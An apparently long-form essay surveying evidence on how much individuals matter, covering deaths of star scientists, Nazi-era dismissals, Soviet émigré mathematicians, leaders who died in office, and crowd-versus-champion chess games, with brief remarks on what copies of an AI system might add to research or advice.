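Collaborators may not miss a star's productivity as such. Oettl (2012), in *Reconceptualizing Stars*, studied the coauthors of 149 immunologists who died, using the acknowledgements in *The Journal of Immunology* as a record of who had helped whom. Of these immunologists, 35 were highly productive and unusually helpful, 28 were helpful but not especially productive, 17 productive but not especially helpful, and 69 neither.

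Oettl compared scientists who had lost a productive or helpful coauthor with those whose dead coauthor had been neither. Relative to the second group, quality-weighted output fell by 16 percent after the death of a coauthor who was both productive and helpful, and by 14 percent after the death of one who was only helpful. The death of a coauthor who was only productive had no measurable effect. Coauthors tended to publish fewer papers whichever kind of scientist had died, with no clear difference between the kinds, but the coauthors of helpful scientists also published in less prominent journals and received fewer citations. The deaths of scientists who had given advice and criticism had the largest effect, while the deaths of those who had given routine technical help had no clear effect.

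Seventeen people is a small group, and Oettl could not always tell which deaths were sudden. He also notes that authors sometimes thank influential scientists because of their status. Still, the result suggests that much of what a star gives collaborators is criticism of their ideas. An AI system could offer criticism to every scientist in a field at once, but Oettl's data don't show how good that criticism would have to be.

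Some of the loss may not depend on exceptional ability. *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (Jaravel, Petkova and Bell, 2018) combines American patent and tax records to study 4,714 inventors who died at 60 or younger and were not selected for eminence. It matches each of them with a living inventor who was born in the same year and had the same number of patent applications. Eight years after the death, the co-inventors of those who died earned 4 percent less than the co-inventors of their living matches and had 15 percent fewer patents, weighted by citations.

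Jaravel and colleagues also looked at the dead inventors' other coworkers and at people two steps away in the network of co-inventors. Neither group showed a comparable loss, so disruption at the firm doesn't explain the result. The loss was greatest for co-inventors who had worked closely with the dead inventor, and it consisted mainly of patents the two would have produced together. Jaravel and colleagues attribute this to losing the experience that two people build up over several projects. If they are right, even an equally talented stranger could not have replaced the dead inventor immediately.

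*Superstar Extinction* predicted that the deaths of "humdrum" coauthors would have smaller effects than the deaths of stars. The 15 percent figure complicates that prediction but doesn't refute it, because patents and journal articles are different measures. It does mean that a fall in collaborators' output doesn't by itself show that the dead person was a genius. Eminence also matters, since Jaravel and colleagues also found important effects on co-inventors when the dead inventor had been unusually accomplished.

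### What these deaths cannot show

The main difficulty is that most of these deaths came too late to measure what the scientists had contributed. Darwin turned 57, the average age at death in *Superstar Extinction*, in 1866, seven years after the *Origin* was published. If he had died then, a comparison of biology before and after his death would have missed nearly everything he contributed. Einstein reached the same age in 1936, two decades after general relativity. Azoulay and colleagues write that they can think of no experiment that would measure what a field gained while its star was alive. The later study also found that fields grew most after the deaths of stars whose areas had been losing momentum, so a star's last years may be a poor guide to the rest of their career.

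The studies don't show whether anyone made the discoveries that the star would have made. Marder (2015), in *Lost voices*, points out that when a scientist dies too early, we also lose the science that person would have done. A field can publish as many papers as before and still never get that work. Citations are a better measure of a paper's value than its existence alone, but they depend partly on who promotes it. Azoulay, Wahlen and Zuckerman Sivan (2018), in *Death of the Salesman, But Not the Sales Force*, argue that promotion by people with a stake in the work skews how scientists value research. The outsiders' high citation counts are good evidence that other scientists found their papers useful, but not that the papers were better than what the star would have written.

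The studies of scientists also come entirely from the life sciences, where most people work in small laboratories. Azoulay and colleagues expect insiders to take over more often in fields that need expensive equipment, and think fields where people work alone might adjust more easily. Each death removed one star and left the others in place, which makes replacement comparatively easy. Replacement might be much harder when a country loses many of its best scientists at once, as Germany did after 1933.

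## Scientists dismissed in Nazi Germany and mathematicians who left the Soviet Union

On 7 April 1933, ten weeks after Hitler became chancellor, the German government passed a law to remove Jews and political opponents from the civil service. Professors were civil servants, so universities soon began dismissing those the law targeted. Joint Data Center's *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention* estimates that about 2,400 of the roughly 133,000 German Jews who had fled by 1944 were academics.

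After 1933 a department could lose several of its best scientists in a year, and there were fewer good replacements to hire because other departments were losing people too. The dismissals are also a natural experiment, because ancestry and politics, not the state of the field, decided who had to leave. Many departments lost nobody, but Göttingen, then perhaps the world's leading centre of mathematics, lost more than half of its mathematicians, including Emmy Noether and Richard Courant.

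### What German universities lost

The economist Fabian Waldinger has used the dismissals to study students, colleagues and whole departments. *Quality Matters* (Waldinger, 2010) followed 690 people who earned doctorates in mathematics at German universities between 1923 and 1938. The universities dismissed about 18 percent of their mathematics professors in 1933 and 1934. Waldinger measured a department's quality by how often other mathematicians cited its professors, and estimated how students were affected when the dismissals lowered that quality.

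An improvement of one standard deviation in faculty quality (roughly the typical gap between a department and the average) raised a student's chance of publishing their dissertation in a top journal by 13 percentage points, of becoming a full professor by 10 points, and of ever being cited by 16 points. According to Times Higher Education's *A lesson from history* (2010), the dismissals most harmed the careers of students whose supervisors had been highly cited.

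Established scientists depended much less on the people around them. *Peer Effects in Science*, which Waldinger circulated in 2009 and published in 2012, covers every physicist, chemist and mathematician at German universities from 1925 to 1938. He found no evidence that the scientists who kept their posts became less productive when their departments lost colleagues, even very eminent ones. An early version of the paper also found that the quality of professors' co-authors strongly affected their output. Professors probably depended less on their departments than students did because they had professional networks outside their university, which most students don't yet have. Similarly, studies of star scientists who died in mid-career found that their co-authors produced less afterwards, but that working at the same institution as the star made no clear difference.

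*Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compares the effects of losing scientists to Nazi dismissals and losing buildings to Allied bombing in the Second World War. The data cover more than 5,000 scientists in 105 German and Austrian science departments between 1926 and 1980. Losing 10 percent of its scientists lowered a department's output by about 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, while losing 10 percent of its buildings lowered it by about 0.05. The bombed departments had recovered by the 1960s, but those that had lost scientists were still behind in 1980, almost fifty years after the dismissals.

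Buildings may have been easy to replace partly because they were ordinary. Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2026) note in *The returns to physical capital* that anyone can buy basic laboratory equipment, and they use this to interpret the German recovery. A physics department that lost a particle accelerator today might take much longer to recover.

The remaining professors were no less productive, but departments still suffered for half a century because they lost the dismissed scientists' own work and had to find replacements. Waldinger found that the dismissal of stars did much more damage than other dismissals, because stars attract other successful scientists. The harm to students probably also contributed to the long decline, since the doctoral students of 1935 would have been the senior professors of 1960.

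Local colleagues may matter more today, at least in some fields. Chandra and Xu (2024), in *Productivity Differences in Fundamental Life-Sciences Discovery*, studied life scientists who moved between institutions. They attribute 40 to 50 percent of the variation in productivity between institutions to the institutions themselves, and 20 to 25 percent of that effect to star researchers. Stars would then account for about 8 to 12 percent of the total variation.

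All of these are losses to particular universities. Many of the dismissed scientists continued their work abroad, so science as a whole lost much less than the fifty-year decline in German departments suggests.

### What American chemistry gained

In *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* (2013), Moser, Voena and Waldinger looked for the corresponding gain in the United States. They studied chemistry because chemists patent much of their work, whereas physics research was often classified, as Moser explained in *Jews who fled Nazis revolutionized US science, Stanford economist says* (2014). The study covers 166 classes of chemical invention between 1920 and 1970. Émigrés had worked in some of these classes, and only other German chemists had worked in the rest.

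After 1933, patenting by US inventors rose 31 percent in the émigrés' patent classes relative to other classes and remained high into the 1950s, according to *German-Jewish Émigrés and Innovation in the United States* (2014), a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research. Because the émigrés might have moved into fields that were already growing in America, Moser and her coauthors made a second estimate. They based it on the fields in which dismissed chemists had worked before 1933, before they could have chosen a field with exile in mind. That estimate also showed a substantial increase.

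Using the patent histories of more than 500,000 inventors, Moser and colleagues found that the increase came from new researchers whom the émigrés attracted. The Americans already in these fields did not become more productive. Waldinger similarly found that stars in Germany mattered for recruitment but had no measurable effect on the output of established colleagues.

Some of the new researchers may have come from the comparison fields, in which case the 31 percent overstates the national gain. Suppose each group of fields produced 100 patents a year, and 13 patents a year then shifted from the comparison group to the émigrés' group. The émigrés' fields would have 30 percent more patents than the others, 113 against 87, but the national total would still be 200. This is an extreme case, and people who had never patented before would add to the total. But a comparison between fields can't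 by itself distinguish new work from work that has moved.

### Soviet mathematicians in American departments

More than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated after the Soviet Union collapsed, and about 30 percent settled in the United States, according to the NBER's summary (2012) of research by George Borjas and Kirk Doran. During the Cold War the two countries had specialised in different parts of mathematics. Soviet mathematicians were especially strong in differential equations, for example, while a larger share of Americans worked in statistics. The newcomers therefore competed much more directly with some Americans than with others.

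In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, Borjas and Doran compared American mathematicians whose research overlapped with the Soviets' with those whose research did not. Those in overlapping fields became less productive after 1992. They were more likely to move to a less prestigious institution or stop publishing, and less likely to write a "home run" paper, one with exceptional influence. The Americans' total output fell, and the Soviet émigrés' work made up for the decline. Borjas and Doran found no evidence that the émigrés had greatly increased the total amount of mathematics produced.

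The limit on posts explains part of this, since university departments don't create a new professorship whenever an able mathematician arrives. Suppose 20 newcomers who can each write three good papers a year take posts from 20 people who each wrote one. If the displaced people leave research, the country gains 40 papers a year rather than 60, so each newcomer's counterfactual impact is two papers a year. If the two groups were equally productive, the country would gain nothing.

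Journal space is another limit. If journals have no room for the additional 40 papers, the number of published papers doesn't rise, and the newcomers' papers displace the weakest ones the journals would otherwise have accepted. Even with unlimited pages, mathematicians have time to read only so many papers, so a new paper takes some of its readers from others.

Americans whose research overlapped with Soviet work might also have lost ground because Soviet results became easier to obtain. An American might have spent years on a problem, only to find it solved in a Russian journal. This could have happened even if nobody had emigrated, so comparisons between countries are useful. Borjas and Doran found that the number of émigrés a country received and how closely it was connected to the world market for mathematical publications explained the differences in how much mathematicians suffered.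 The first factor is consistent with competition for posts, and the second with competition for pages and readers, but also with the spread of Soviet results.

These limits also make the total hard to interpret. If journals print a fixed number of papers, the total won't rise even if the papers get better. Citations only partly solve this problem, because they also depend on how much mathematicians have time to read. So the evidence that the newcomers displaced Americans is stronger than the evidence that they added little to mathematics.

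In "Which Peers Matter?" (2015), Borjas and Doran studied the mathematicians who stayed in the former Soviet Union. They again found strong competition between people working on the same ideas, but also found that losing a high-quality collaborator was harmful. A good mathematician can therefore help a co-author but hurt somebody working alone on the same problem.

The émigré chemists seem to have done more for American science than the Soviet mathematicians did, but the studies don't directly contradict each other. The people already in the field did not become more productive in either case. The clearest difference is that American chemistry attracted additional researchers. Chemists could find work in industry, and the patent office did not limit how many patents it granted, whereas research mathematicians depended mostly on university posts. This is a plausible explanation for the difference,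 though no study has tested the two cases against each other.

### When more researchers means less able researchers

Émigrés arrive already trained, and many are exceptionally able. A country that expands research by recruiting from its own population may have to take people who are less suited to the work. In *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, Ekerdt and Wu (2024) argue that this has happened in the United States, and that it has made ideas seem to be running out faster than they are.

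The usual argument for that worry comes from "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and three other economists. The United States has many times more researchers than it had in the mid-twentieth century, yet its technology improves no faster, so each researcher seems to contribute much less. Bloom and his coauthors conclude that ideas are getting harder to find, while Ekerdt and Wu reply that good researchers are also getting harder to find.

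Ekerdt and Wu have no direct measure of ability over the whole period, so they infer it from earnings and careers. People who left research had been earning about 5 percent less than those who stayed, which suggests that the researchers closest to leaving were less able than average. Earnings among researchers also became more unequal as the profession grew, as one would expect if it was admitting people with a wider range of ability. The main cause in their model is the growth of higher education. They report that college graduates made up 10.4 percent of American workers in 1960 and about 37 percent in 2017.

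Ekerdt and Wu estimate that average ability has fallen by 37 to 53 percent since 1960, according to a version of their abstract that the economist Noah Smith quotes on his blog, Noahpinion. Their main estimate has changed between drafts, from 60 percent in May 2024 to 49 percent that November. The July 2026 appendix gives 52.6 percent for 1960 to 2021.

Suppose the number of researchers rises sixfold, close to the actual increase between 1960 and 2017, while technology continues to improve at the same rate. Output per researcher then falls to a sixth of its former level. But if average ability has fallen by 53 percent, total research ability is only about 2.8 times (6 × 0.47) what it was, and output per unit of ability has fallen to a little over a third of its former level. If average ability has fallen by 37 percent, output per unit of ability has fallen to about a quarter. On either estimate,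 ideas have become harder to find, but by much less than a count of researchers suggests.

The distinction matters for long-run growth because the fall in ability should stop once the share of people in research stops rising. In one example, Ekerdt and Wu assume that the population grows by 1 percent a year. Their model predicts long-run technological growth of 0.58 percent a year without accounting for the change in ability, and 1.08 percent after accounting for it.

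The weakest part of Ekerdt and Wu's argument is its use of earnings. Their estimate is sensitive to changes in inequality, and pay among American graduates may have become more unequal for reasons unrelated to ability, such as technology that increases the rewards for top performers. They also have some evidence that doesn't depend on earnings. Scientists and engineers in a later cohort had lower and more varied scores on an aptitude test than those in an earlier one, while other workers' scores showed no such change. Inventors who received their first patent in the 2010s also got about 43 percent fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for the year of the patent, though Ekerdt and Wu caution that differences in experience could explain part of that gap.

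### Which limits would apply to AI researchers

Noahpinion argues that when a country hires a thousand more scientists, their average ability usually falls because it has already hired its best candidates, whereas copies of an AI system would all be equally able. It adds that AI agents could work on many research questions in parallel even if they were poor at collaborating on a single one.

This also affects how forecasters should use historical data. In the sixfold example, human research ability rose by a factor of 2.8 to 3.8. Someone who counted only researchers would infer a parallelisation exponent λ of about 0.58 to 0.74, even if there were no duplicated work and no queues for equipment. Applying that λ to identical AI systems would underestimate the benefit of adding more of them. But duplicated work also lowers λ, and copies might duplicate more work than people do. The Americans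 who lost most after 1992 were those whose research overlapped with the newcomers', and copies of one model overlap almost completely in what they know. Adding copies would be useful only if they chose different problems or approaches.

AI systems that do research don't need professorships, so they could add to the number of researchers without taking anyone's post, though universities might still decide to hire fewer people. Computing power would limit how many could run at once. Developers can copy a trained model immediately, so each new copy doesn't need decades of training under good supervisors. A country that lost these systems could replace them as soon as it obtained the model and the computers, whereas German departments had not replaced their scientists after almost fifty years.

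Online publication has largely removed the limit on pages, but the limit on attention would be harder to avoid, because additional papers are of little use if nobody reads them. AI systems could read one another's papers, which would help in fields where they can also test the results and build on them. Attention would still be scarce wherever people have to decide what to do with a result, as when a hospital chooses a treatment or a funder chooses which expensive experiment to pay for. Additional AI researchers would partly be competing for these people's attention, much as the Soviet mathematicians competed with Americans for posts and readers.

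## National leaders who died by chance

If one scientist misses a discovery, another can usually make it later, so losing a scientist mostly means a delay. Political decisions are harder to make up for later. A new government can give collectivised farms back to the people who work them, but it can't undo the years in which the state ran them. A leader's counterfactual impact can therefore easily be negative, if the person who would otherwise have held the office would have done better.

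In *The Hero in History* (1943), Sidney Hook distinguished between "eventful" and "event-making" people. His example of an eventful person was the Dutch boy of legend who saved a town by putting his finger in a leaking dike. Anyone else standing there could have done the same. An event-making person changes what happens through unusual intelligence, will or character, and may have helped create the turning point. Hook's main example was Lenin, without whom he thought there would have been no October Revolution. The boy and Lenin might have equally large counterfactual impacts, but only Lenin's would be evidence that rare ability matters.

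Hook, like Carlyle and Spencer, argued from particular cases. Economists have since tried to measure how much leaders matter by studying many countries.

### Growth before and after a death

Simply comparing economic growth under different leaders is misleading, because voters and rivals tend to remove leaders when the economy is doing badly. A new leader may then get the credit for a recovery that was coming anyway. *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) avoids this problem by looking at leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents. Of the 1,108 national leaders in the data for 1945 to 2000, 77 died this way, and Jones and Olken could use 57 of the deaths. Heart disease was the most common cause, but Harold Holt of Australia drowned while skin-diving and Don Stephen Senanayake of Sri Lanka fell from a horse. Jones and Olken left out assassinations, because assassins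 may be responding to events in the country.

For each death, they compared average growth in the five years before with average growth in the five years after, ignoring the year of the death itself. Averaging these changes would reveal little, because growth should rise after the death of a bad leader and fall after the death of a good one. The average change was in fact almost exactly zero. Jones and Olken therefore asked whether the changes were unusually *large* in either direction:

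$$J = \text{average of}\ \frac{(\text{change in growth})^2}{\text{normal variance of such changes in that country}}.$$

If leaders made no difference, $J$ would be about 1. It was 1.31. To turn this into an effect on growth, let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of annual growth (about 6 percentage points in these countries), $T$ the number of years on each side of the death, and $\rho$ the correlation in quality between one leader and the next. Then the effect of a leader one standard deviation better than average is

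$$\theta = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{J-1}{T(1-\rho)}}.$$

With $T = 5$ and $\rho = 0$, this comes to about 1.5 percentage points of growth a year. A leader better than about five in six others would therefore leave the country about 16 percent richer after a decade than an average leader would. If successive leaders resemble each other, the true effect must be larger to produce the same $J$, about 2.1 points at $\rho = 0.5$.

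The evidence for this is good but not overwhelming. If leaders didn't matter, a $J$ this large would still turn up about 6 percent of the time. For a second test, which makes fewer assumptions about how growth behaves, the equivalent figure was 2 percent. Both results were stronger without leaders who had been in office less than two years. Jones and Olken also tested false death dates, five or six years before the real ones, and found nothing unusual.

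The effect on growth came from autocracies. Among 29 autocrats, a one-standard-deviation difference in leader quality corresponded to about 2.1 percentage points of annual growth, while the deaths of 22 democratic leaders had no detectable effect. Autocrats seemed to matter most in countries without political parties or a legislature, although only nine of them ruled without parties. There were also unusual changes in inflation after autocrats died. Jones and Olken found no convincing change in government spending, trade or armed conflict.

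Mozambique is one of the most dramatic cases. Samora Machel nationalised all private land after taking power in 1975, most Portuguese settlers fled, and an insurgency began. Income per person shrank by an average of 7.7 percent a year until he died in a plane crash in 1986. His successor, Joaquim Chissano, moved towards free markets and made peace with the insurgents, and growth averaged 2.4 percent a year after Machel's death. Any one case could be a coincidence, and growth didn't noticeably change after many of the other deaths.

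### Assassins who hit and assassins who missed

In November 1939 Hitler left a Munich beer hall thirteen minutes before a bomb went off. Bad weather had stopped him from flying back to Berlin, so he had to leave early to catch a train. *Hit or Miss?* (Jones and Olken 2007, published 2009) uses luck of this kind as another natural experiment. Assassination attempts are more common in times of crisis, so comparing countries that had one with countries that didn't would be unfair. The paper instead compares successful attempts with failed ones, because whether an attempt succeeds is mostly chance.

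"Hit or Miss? The Effect of Assassinations on Institutions and War" (Jones and Olken, 2009) uses newspaper archives to identify 298 attempts on national leaders between 1875 and 2004. In 251 of these, the assassin fired the gun or set off the bomb, and 59 leaders died. A country was 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy after the killing of an autocrat than after a failed attempt on one. Later changes of leader were also 19 points more likely to follow the country's institutional rules. Killing a democratic leader had no comparable effect.

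This comparison doesn't show whether the deaths helped democracy or the failed attempts harmed it, since an autocrat who survives may crack down on opponents. Jones and Olken tried to separate the two by matching years with an attempt to similar years without one. They concluded that the deaths accounted for most of the effect, though they call this analysis more speculative.

Successful assassinations also seemed to intensify small armed conflicts, whereas natural deaths had shown no effect on conflict. Fifty-seven natural deaths may be too few to detect changes in something as rare as war. The killing itself may also provoke fighting, in which case the effect has little to do with losing that particular leader.

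### Why it is hard to say which leaders mattered

Even if leaders matter in general, it may not be possible to tell which ones did. In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings (2020) borrowed a method from economics for estimating how much individual teachers raise test scores. They treated growth under a leader as the sum of the leader's own contribution, the country's usual performance and random noise, after allowing for regional conditions. They estimated a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points for leaders' contributions, close to Jones and Olken's figure, and about 4.6 points a year for the noise.

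With that much noise, most of an unusually good record is probably luck. Leaving aside uncertainty about the country's usual growth, the best estimate of a leader's contribution is the excess growth during their term multiplied by

$$\psi = \frac{\sigma_L^2}{\sigma_L^2 + \sigma_e^2/T},$$

where $\sigma_L$ is the spread of leaders' contributions, $\sigma_e$ the noise and $T$ the number of years in office. For a leader who serves six years, $\psi$ is about a third. If the economy grew 3 points a year faster than usual, the leader should get credit for about 1 point. To be reasonably confident that such a leader had helped at all, one would need to see growth more than 6 points a year above normal for the whole six years.

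Easterly and Pennings could not distinguish the contributions of 602 out of 646 leaders to economic growth from zero. In simulations, judging leaders by average growth during their terms gave a typical error of 3.2 percentage points, more than twice the error from assuming that all leaders are equally good. They ranked Seretse Khama, the first president of Botswana, first. Deng Xiaoping, whom many people credit with China's boom, ranked 186th, because Chinese growth was very volatile and was also high under most of the country's other leaders.

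The list of successes includes four prime ministers from Japan's post-war boom, Shigeru Yoshida, Nobusuke Kishi, Hayato Ikeda and Eisaku Sato, while Junichiro Koizumi, who governed from 2001, is among the failures. The difference seems more likely to reflect timing than ability, because a country rebuilding after a war and catching up with richer ones grows faster than it does fifty years later. The method allows each country one constant level of performance, so leaders tend to get credit or blame for the period in which they governed. Easterly and Pennings acknowledge that their model deliberately favours leaders, and the list also changes when they use other sources of growth data.

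### Shuffling the leaders

Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, instead used every change of leader. They measured how closely each country's economic growth matched its leaders' terms. Then they shuffled the leaders into a random order, keeping the length of each one's time in office, and measured again. If leaders matter, growth should match the real terms better than the shuffled ones.

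American mayors show why the shuffling is necessary. Differences between mayors appeared to explain 60.8 percent of the variation in local employment growth, but shuffled mayors explained 60.6 percent on average. Employment tends to have good and bad spells that last for years, so any mayor whose term happens to cover a good spell will look successful.

When national leaders' terms were shuffled at random, only 3 of 1,000 shuffles fitted growth as well as the real terms did. Berry and Fowler estimated that leaders account for about 24 percent of the variation in growth within countries, and that a leader one standard deviation above average adds about 1.5 percentage points a year. This agreement with Jones and Olken is reassuring because the two methods have different weaknesses. A sudden death can disrupt an economy whoever takes over, which might inflate Jones and Olken's estimate, but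 Berry and Fowler's test is much less sensitive to this. Their test includes leaders who lost office because growth was poor, though their simulations suggest that this biases the results very little.

The three studies disagree mainly about democracies. Berry and Fowler found little sign of leader effects in 35 countries that had always been democratic, which fits Jones and Olken's result. Easterly and Pennings estimated that leaders' contributions to growth vary almost as much in established democracies as elsewhere, with a standard deviation of 1.04 points against 1.35, and the difference could be due to chance. The studies may disagree partly because they define democracy differently. Democratic leaders may well also have some effect on growth that is too small for Berry and Fowler's test to detect. The test becomes reliable in most settings only when leaders account for about 15 percent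 of the variation in growth, and Easterly and Pennings' figures imply about 14 percent within democracies.

The test detects differences only between people who actually became leaders. If elections consistently select similar people, replacing one with another will change little, though replacing one with a random member of the public might be a disaster. A null result for democracies would therefore not mean that anybody could govern one.

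### Company heads and coaches

Berry and Fowler also studied the chief executives of nearly 600 large American companies. They looked at nine outcomes, including investment, debt and profitability, and found that chief executives had a clear effect on only one, the amount of cash the company held. Earlier studies typically reported large effects, but Berry and Fowler argue that those studies didn't allow for trends within a company that continue whoever is in charge. Their test compares one chief executive with another, so a company may still badly need somebody in the job, even if it would do about as well under anyone it would plausibly hire.

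By contrast, sports coaches accounted for at least a fifth of the variation in teams' winning records in every American league that Berry and Fowler examined.

Even among coaches, individual greatness takes a long time to establish. In simulated leagues where every coach was equally good, at least one coach matched the best first season by any National Football League coach 62 percent of the time. No coach's record was clearly better than luck would produce until he had served five seasons. By contrast, only 5 of 10,000 simulated leagues produced a record like Bill Belichick's in his first 17 seasons with the New England Patriots.

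### Authority and judgement

In Hook's terms, these studies can show that national leaders are eventful, but they don't show that leaders are event-making. A change in growth after a leader's death could reflect the leader's ability, their aims, or the power of the office. To do better than Machel, Chissano only needed to want different policies and be in a position to adopt them. Similarly, if a country becomes more democratic after an assassin kills its dictator, the most likely explanation is that the dictator had been preventing it.

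The difference between autocracies and democracies also points to authority as the source of leaders' impact. There is no obvious reason why autocrats without a legislature should vary more in intelligence than other leaders, but they have more freedom to act on their beliefs. Some evidence does favour ability. Berry and Fowler cite work by Timothy Besley and colleagues, who found that growth falls when a less educated leader replaces a more educated one, and rises when the reverse happens. But education is only a rough measure of ability, and many people who never hold office also have degrees.

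The person with authority can rely on someone else's judgement. General Emílio Médici ruled Brazil during the boom of the early 1970s, and he appears on Easterly and Pennings' list of successes. They note that people often credit his finance minister, Antônio Delfim Netto. An AI adviser could perhaps do what Delfim Netto did, but it would still need a leader who took its advice, as Médici took his.

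For this reason, the 1.5 points of growth are not an estimate of what AI advice would add. The effect of advice might be much smaller. Machel probably did not lack clever people who could have told him that his policies were failing, and a ruler who ignores one good adviser can also ignore many copies of it. But the effect might also be larger, because all these studies measure differences between leaders. A mistake that every leader makes does not affect the results, and an adviser that corrected it could help them all. Copies of an AI system could also advise ministries and central banks as well as heads of government.

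It would be hard to tell from national results whether the advice was good. Growth has 4.6 points of noise a year, so it would take about 84 years of data from a single country to show clearly that an adviser had raised it by one point. Copies of one system could advise 84 countries at once and in principle provide as much evidence in a year, which no human leader could do. The comparison would be fair only if the countries receiving the advice were chosen at random, because governments that chose to use it might well have been better run already. Forecasting tournaments are a more practical way to measure judgement, since everyone answers the same questions and participants don't need to govern a country.

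## One chess champion against thousands of players

No two leaders govern the same country at the same time, so it is hard to tell whose judgement was better. Chess allows a more direct comparison, because one exceptional player and a crowd of weaker ones can play each other. Websites have hosted several games in which a crowd votes on each of its moves. In 1999 a crowd nearly drew with Garry Kasparov, then the highest-rated player in the world. In 2025 another crowd drew with Magnus Carlsen, the world number one.

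### Kasparov versus the World

Microsoft hosted the 1999 game online from 21 June to 22 October. Kasparov played white and moved every other day. Anyone could vote on the reply, and the World played whichever move got the most votes. Microsoft counted more than 50,000 voters in total, and about 5,000 people voted on a typical move.

Anatoly Karpov, an earlier world champion, had easily beaten an online crowd in 1996. To avoid another easy win, Microsoft recruited four strong players aged 14 to 19 as coaches, who each recommended a move and explained it. It also set up a discussion forum. *The Kasparov-World Match* (Marko and Haworth, 1999) reports that 90 to 95 percent of voters saw only the coaches' moves. Of the minority who used the forum, 10 to 20 became regular analysts.

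One of the coaches, 15-year-old Irina Krush, connected these analysts with the voters. On move 10 she proposed a queen move that nobody had played in a recorded game, and Kasparov later called it a great move. She spent much of her time on the forum and kept a public *analysis tree*, a branching record of possible moves, replies and the arguments for each. From move 10 to move 50, the World always played the move she recommended, even when the other three coaches all disagreed with her.

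Some of Krush's best recommendations began as other people's ideas. In *The Greatest Game in the History of Chess*, Krush and Regan (1999) credit the pawn advance on move 18, Krush's favourite, to the Russian grandmaster Alexander Khalifman. Another pawn advance, on move 26, came from a forum member who called himself "Yasha". Krush asked the grandmaster Ron Henley, one of her trainers, to check the most worrying variations overnight before she recommended it. The other three coaches preferred a different move, but Yasha's won the vote by 42.61 percent to 42.14.

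After 50 moves the World could still have drawn with perfect play, as computer analysis later proved. On move 51 the voters rejected Krush's recommendation for the first time in 40 moves. Some people claimed to have rigged that vote. Microsoft denied it, but one participant showed that he could cast 5 percent of the votes on a move by himself. The World made the losing mistake on move 54, when it followed Krush's advice to give up a pawn. The other three coaches had recommended queen moves that would have kept the draw.

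Many participants instead blamed move 58, when Krush's recommendation reached Microsoft late and the voters chose a move that the forum's analysts knew would lose. But Krush's move would have lost too. Ken Regan, an international master who had helped the World, argued after the game that her move would have drawn, but *Garry Kasparov vs. the Rest of the World* (1999) reports that an exhaustive computer analysis then found two wins for Kasparov that everyone had missed. The World resigned after Kasparov's 62nd move.

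### Voting, selecting and dividing the work

The World combined its members' efforts by voting on moves, choosing among proposals and dividing up the analysis. How much a larger crowd helps depends on which of these methods it uses.

Suppose 1,000 players face a position with 30 possible moves, in which the best move looks like a mistake. Each player independently has a 1 percent chance of choosing it. The chance that at least one of them does so is

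$$1 - 0.99^{1000} \approx 99.996\%.$$

At least one of the 1,000 players almost always finds the best move, but on average only 10 choose it, so it almost always loses the vote. If the other 990 spread their votes evenly over the 29 worse moves, each of those gets about 34 votes and the best move comes last. If 300 players fall for the same tempting mistake, the World plays that move.

Voting works much better when the best move is slightly more popular than the alternatives. If 1,001 people choose independently between two moves, and each has a 51 percent chance of preferring the better one, the majority is right about 74 percent of the time. With 10,001 voters, it is right about 98 percent of the time. But if each voter has only a 49 percent chance of being right, the majority's chance of choosing correctly falls from about 26 percent with 1,001 voters to about 2 percent with 10,001.

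The number of weak players therefore matters less than whether they make the same mistakes. The physicist Michael Nielsen mentions in *Kasparov versus the World* that 2.4 percent of the votes on one move were for illegal moves. Such votes did little harm because they were too few and too scattered to beat a move a coach had recommended.

Selecting the best proposal requires a judge who can recognise it. In the example with 1,000 players, a perfect judge would almost always find the best move among the proposals, and even 300 players would give a 95 percent chance of success. If the judge recognises the best move only half the time, the crowd succeeds about half the time, and adding a million players wouldn't help.

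The World had this problem on move 54, when its coaches proposed two moves that would have drawn but it chose a move that lost. Today an *endgame table*, a computer's complete list of results for positions with few pieces, would show immediately which moves draw. Such a table is a *verifier*, a procedure for checking whether a proposed answer is right. In 1999 nobody had one for the seven pieces left on the board.

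Dividing the work helps because a player has to consider many possible continuations. If each turn allows 30 moves, the next two turns can go 900 ways. Ten analysts who can each check 90 of these could cover them all by dividing them up. If each analyst chose 90 at random, they would cover only about 65 percent, because many would check the same lines. Krush's analysis tree reduced this duplication by showing everyone what others had already examined.

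Even a perfectly organised crowd gets diminishing returns from adding analysts, because looking one turn further ahead takes 30 times as much work. A thousand times as many analysts would see only about two turns further, or one more move by each side. Strong players see further because they ignore most of the possibilities. If only three moves deserve attention at each turn, a thousand times as many analysts would see about six turns further. Adding analysts therefore helps a crowd more when its members know which moves to ignore.

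### Carlsen versus the World

The 2025 game took place on Chess.com from 4 April to 20 May. TarjeiJS reports in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players In Largest-Ever Online Chess* that the players cast 508,000 votes, so the average participant voted on only three or four of the 32 moves.

| | Kasparov, 1999 | Carlsen, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | more than 50,000 | about 143,000 |
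| Votes on a typical move | about 5,000 | about 16,000 |
| Official coaches | 4 | 5 |
| Starting position | standard | shuffled |
| Chess programs | both sides used them | against the rules |
| Length | 62 moves | 32 moves |
| Result | Kasparov won | draw |

The match was played as Chess960, a variant with a shuffled starting position, so neither side could rely on memorised openings. Chess.com had predicted in its notice of the match, *Announcing*, that Carlsen would almost certainly win, and by a wide margin.

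The World nearly lost the game on move 5. About 35 percent of voters chose a bishop move that would have lost a piece for nothing, and the move the World played beat it by only 700 votes. In *Magnus Vs. The World Update*, Dane Mattson, one of the coaches, writing as Fischwitsch, says early voters repeatedly favoured a pawn advance that attacked Carlsen's queen but seemed to leave a permanent weakness. Other players talked them out of it several times, with analysis and sometimes memes, but on move 12 the pawn advance won the vote.

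Carlsen was pleased to see the move, but later decided it was a good one, because he had overlooked a follow-up that made the position equal. The crowd had in a sense been right and its coaches wrong. But the voters probably hadn't seen the follow-up either. A similar pawn advance had been popular for several moves, and Mattson thought they simply wanted to attack the queen.

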